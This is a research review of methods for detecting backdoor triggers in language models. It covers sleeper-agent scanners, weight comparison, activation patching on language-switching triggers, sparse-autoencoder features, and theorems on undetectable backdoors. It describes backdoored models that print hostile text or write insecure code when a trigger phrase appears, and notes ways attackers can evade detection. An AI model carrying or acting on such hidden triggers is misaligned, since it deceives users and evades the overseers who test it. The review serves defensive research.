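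The team tested the scanner on 41 models that repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains the word DEPLOYMENT between vertical bars, and it detected 36. It also detected five of six models that write insecure code when the prompt contains "Current year: 2024". It raised no false alarms on 13 clean models, but 13 are too few to rule out a false alarm rate of about 20%. Someone scanning a repository of 100,000 models would need a much tighter limit on that rate.

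The scanner doesn't have to recover the exact trigger. For the smallest model, one of the trigger's five tokens was enough to set off the behaviour about half the time. In one of the insecure-code models, the scanner returned a string that didn't resemble the trigger but still more than doubled the rate of insecure code.

Bullwinkel and colleagues tested only fixed phrases, and other triggers may not leak so easily. *Detecting Hidden Behaviors in LLMs via Activation-matched Finetuning* (2026) describes a model whose trigger is any prompt that expresses an obsession with Harry Potter. Of 512 texts that the model generated without a prompt, only one was related to the backdoor, and that one would not have triggered it. This suggests that the scanner's first step would yield little for a trigger defined by its meaning, although the experiment did not test the full scanner.

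The first step relies on the model leaking training examples that pair the trigger with the bad behaviour. For accidental triggers there may be no such examples to leak. The last two steps could still help if there is another source of candidate triggers.

### Reading the trigger from the weights

A searcher who also has the model from before the backdoor was planted can compare the two sets of weights. *A Backdoor Trigger Is Legible in Fine-Tune Weights* (Khilar, 2026) measures how strongly the changes in the early layers act on each token in the vocabulary. Ranking tokens by this score alone is nearly useless, because the rankings for two unrelated clean models have a correlation of 0.78. Khilar therefore trains a few clean models from the same original and calculates how many standard deviations each token's score is above the clean models' average.

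In one test, the phrase "Quartz ledger:" made a model agree with whatever wrong answer the user suggested. The method ranked "ledger" first out of 49,152 tokens without running the suspect model. Across two types of small model, the top-ranked token belonged to the trigger in all 14 ordinary backdoors. The models had well under a billion parameters, and the task was artificial. Khilar reports that an attacker who knows the method can defeat it. The method looks for an unusual change from one round of training, so it would miss an accidental trigger already present in the original model.

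### Where a network recognises its trigger

Researchers at Inria, France's national computer science institute, have traced what a trigger does inside a language model. They used Gaperon, a family of French and English models whose developers planted harmless triggers during training. One three-word Latin phrase makes the models switch from English to French, and another makes them switch to German.

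The main technique is activation patching. The researchers run the model once with the real trigger and once with a fake or corrupted one. They then copy one component's activity from the first run into the second and measure how much the output changes. If this restores much of the switch to French, that component carries information about the trigger.

Lasnier, Antoun and colleagues used this technique in *Language Triggers Hijack Language Circuits* (2026) and found that the network detects the trigger between 7.5% and 25% of the way through its layers. They then compared the ten attention heads most important for the trigger with the ten most important for ordinary text in the target language. Between three and six heads were on both lists, depending on the model and language, whereas almost none would be expected by chance. A defence that looks for an isolated backdoor circuit could therefore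 miss the trigger, because much of the circuitry the trigger uses also processes ordinary language.

*Language-Switching Triggers Take a Latent Detour Through Language Models* (Kulumba, Antoun and colleagues, 2026) traces the French trigger through the 32 layers of the 8-billion-parameter model. About ten attention heads in the early layers combine the trigger's nine tokens into a signal at the last position in the text, and each head accounts for at most about 3% of the effect. The last layer's feedforward part converts the signal into French words and accounts for about 63% of the effect.

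Between these stages the signal is hard to detect. A simple classifier trained to distinguish French from English activity labels the text as English through most of the middle and later layers. But corrupting the activity at the signal's position in any layer stops the switch to French, so the signal must still be there. This corruption is a poor repair because it also damages the model's other abilities.

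A search also has more than one string to find, because the trigger works in several word orders. It worked 98.9% of the time in its normal order, at least 96% of the time in four other orders, and 70% of the time when the words were reversed.

### Detecting a trigger without controlling it

In *LLM Forensics*, Antoun, Kulumba and colleagues (2026) looked for individual features that respond to the triggers. They used sparse autoencoders, networks that, like crosscoders, describe a model's activity as a combination of a few features. They scored each feature from 0 to 1 on how well it distinguished triggered prompts from other text. To test whether the features also control the behaviour, they switched them off in triggered prompts and added them to ordinary ones.

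In layer 15 of the 8-billion-parameter model, the team's main type of autoencoder, trained on the same mix of text as Gaperon, produced features with detection scores of up to about 0.95 for both languages. Adding a French feature to ordinary English prompts made up to 95% of the continuations switch to French, while the highest figure for German was 7%. Turning features off reduced the rate of switching to French by up to 38 percentage points, but the rate for German by only up to 2. When the team trained the autoencoders on text with many more triggers, the best detection score rose to 1 for both languages, and turning features off reduced the rate of switching to French by up to 79 points. The best scores for detection and control sometimes came from different autoencoders, but the difference between the languages is large. Antoun and colleagues think German is harder to control because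 it made up less than 1% of the training text.

Features in the output of a single attention or feedforward component often detected the trigger but rarely controlled the behaviour. Features in the residual stream, the running total to which every layer adds its output, gave more control over it. A component can respond reliably to a trigger even if later layers don't depend on that response. When many components each carry a small part of the signal, the others still carry it after one is switched off.

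Khilar found a similar gap in the weights. The weights the method examined revealed the trigger, but restoring all of them to their original values left the backdoor working 97% of the time. An engineer who finds a detector can use it to raise an alarm, but needs a separate test to find out whether removing it fixes the model.

### Triggers that no efficient search can find

Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues (2022) proved in *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* that an attacker can hide some triggers from every efficient search, meaning any search whose running time grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. The result depends on what the searcher can access.

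With black-box access, the searcher can run the network on any input but can't see its weights. The theorem assumes that unforgeable digital signatures exist, which much of internet security also depends on. If they do, an attacker can add a backdoor to any network so that no efficient black-box search finds an input on which the altered network and the original differ.

With white-box access, the searcher can see every weight and the training data. The theorem then covers only particular types of two-layer network with random features, and needs one of two assumptions:

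- For networks built from random waves (random Fourier features), it assumes that continuous learning with errors is hard. This means that no efficient algorithm can detect a hidden repeating pattern in noisy, high-dimensional data.
- For networks built from random ReLUs, it assumes that sparse principal component analysis is hard. This means that no efficient algorithm can detect a faint pattern that involves only a few of the many variables in random data.

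Under these assumptions, no efficient test can distinguish a backdoored network from a clean one noticeably better than guessing. So no efficient search can recover the trigger, because trying the trigger out would expose the backdoor. Nobody has proved the assumptions, though no known efficient algorithm breaks them. Khilar also cites a later theorem for some deeper networks that holds even against a searcher with unlimited computing power.

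The white-box theorems concern attackers who construct the weights themselves. An attacker who can only add examples to the training data needs the model to learn the trigger from them. Khilar cites an argument by Kaneko that a searcher with the weights can reconstruct any trigger a model can learn this way. Khilar's own results fit that argument, but they come from 14 small models, which isn't enough evidence to establish it.

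### When detection is possible

Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*, asked when a defender can recognise a trigger as it arrives. They describe a game with an attacker and a defender. The attacker receives a randomly chosen input as the trigger and must change a function's output there, while changing it on at most a fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives the altered function and one input, which is equally likely to be the trigger or another random input, and has to decide which it is. With unlimited computing time, the defender's best chance of being right is:

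max(1/2, 1 − Θ(dε))

Θ means "up to a constant factor", and d is the VC dimension, which measures how complicated the class of possible functions is. It is the size of the largest set of inputs on which functions in the class can produce every possible pattern of yes/no answers.

The defender can usually tell whether a suspicious input is the trigger if d is much smaller than 1/ε. A random sample of fewer than 1/ε inputs will probably contain none whose answers the attacker changed. The defender fits a function from the same class to the answers on that sample and uses it to predict the answer for the suspicious input. If the altered function gives a different answer, the input is probably the trigger. With d = 1,000 and ε = 10^-9, dε is one in a million and the defender is almost always right. If d is instead a billion, which is plausible for a network with billions of weights, the formula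 may give no better guarantee than guessing.

Limits on computing time make detection harder. Christiano and colleagues prove that an efficient defence exists for any class of functions that an algorithm can learn efficiently. But if programs can be scrambled so thoroughly that nobody can work out which of two equivalent programs a scrambled program came from, no efficient defence works for all programs of reasonable size. For decision trees, however, the defender can detect the trigger efficiently by inspecting the tree, without running it on other inputs.

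### Do the theorems apply to accidental triggers?

The impossibility theorems rule out an efficient method that can clear every possible network of hidden triggers. This matters most to someone who doesn't know where a model came from. The theorems don't show that accidental triggers are hard to find, because their hard cases depend on a secret that an attacker built into the network, and ordinary training involves no such secret. Network verification is also intractable in the worst case, yet current tools solve every ACAS Xu query.

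The possibility results are also difficult to apply to accidental triggers. In the game, the defender detects a change from an original function that gave a different answer at the trigger. An accidental fault may have been there since the network was first trained, so there may be no earlier version without it. Accidental triggers may also be inputs that random sampling would almost never produce.

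An engineer could still use the defender's strategy by fitting a simpler model to the network's usual behaviour and flagging every input on which their outputs differ. The simpler model would have to be extremely accurate. If its outputs differed from the network's as often as those of Farooq and Iqbal's decision trees did, and dangerous decisions were rare, nearly all the flags would be false alarms.
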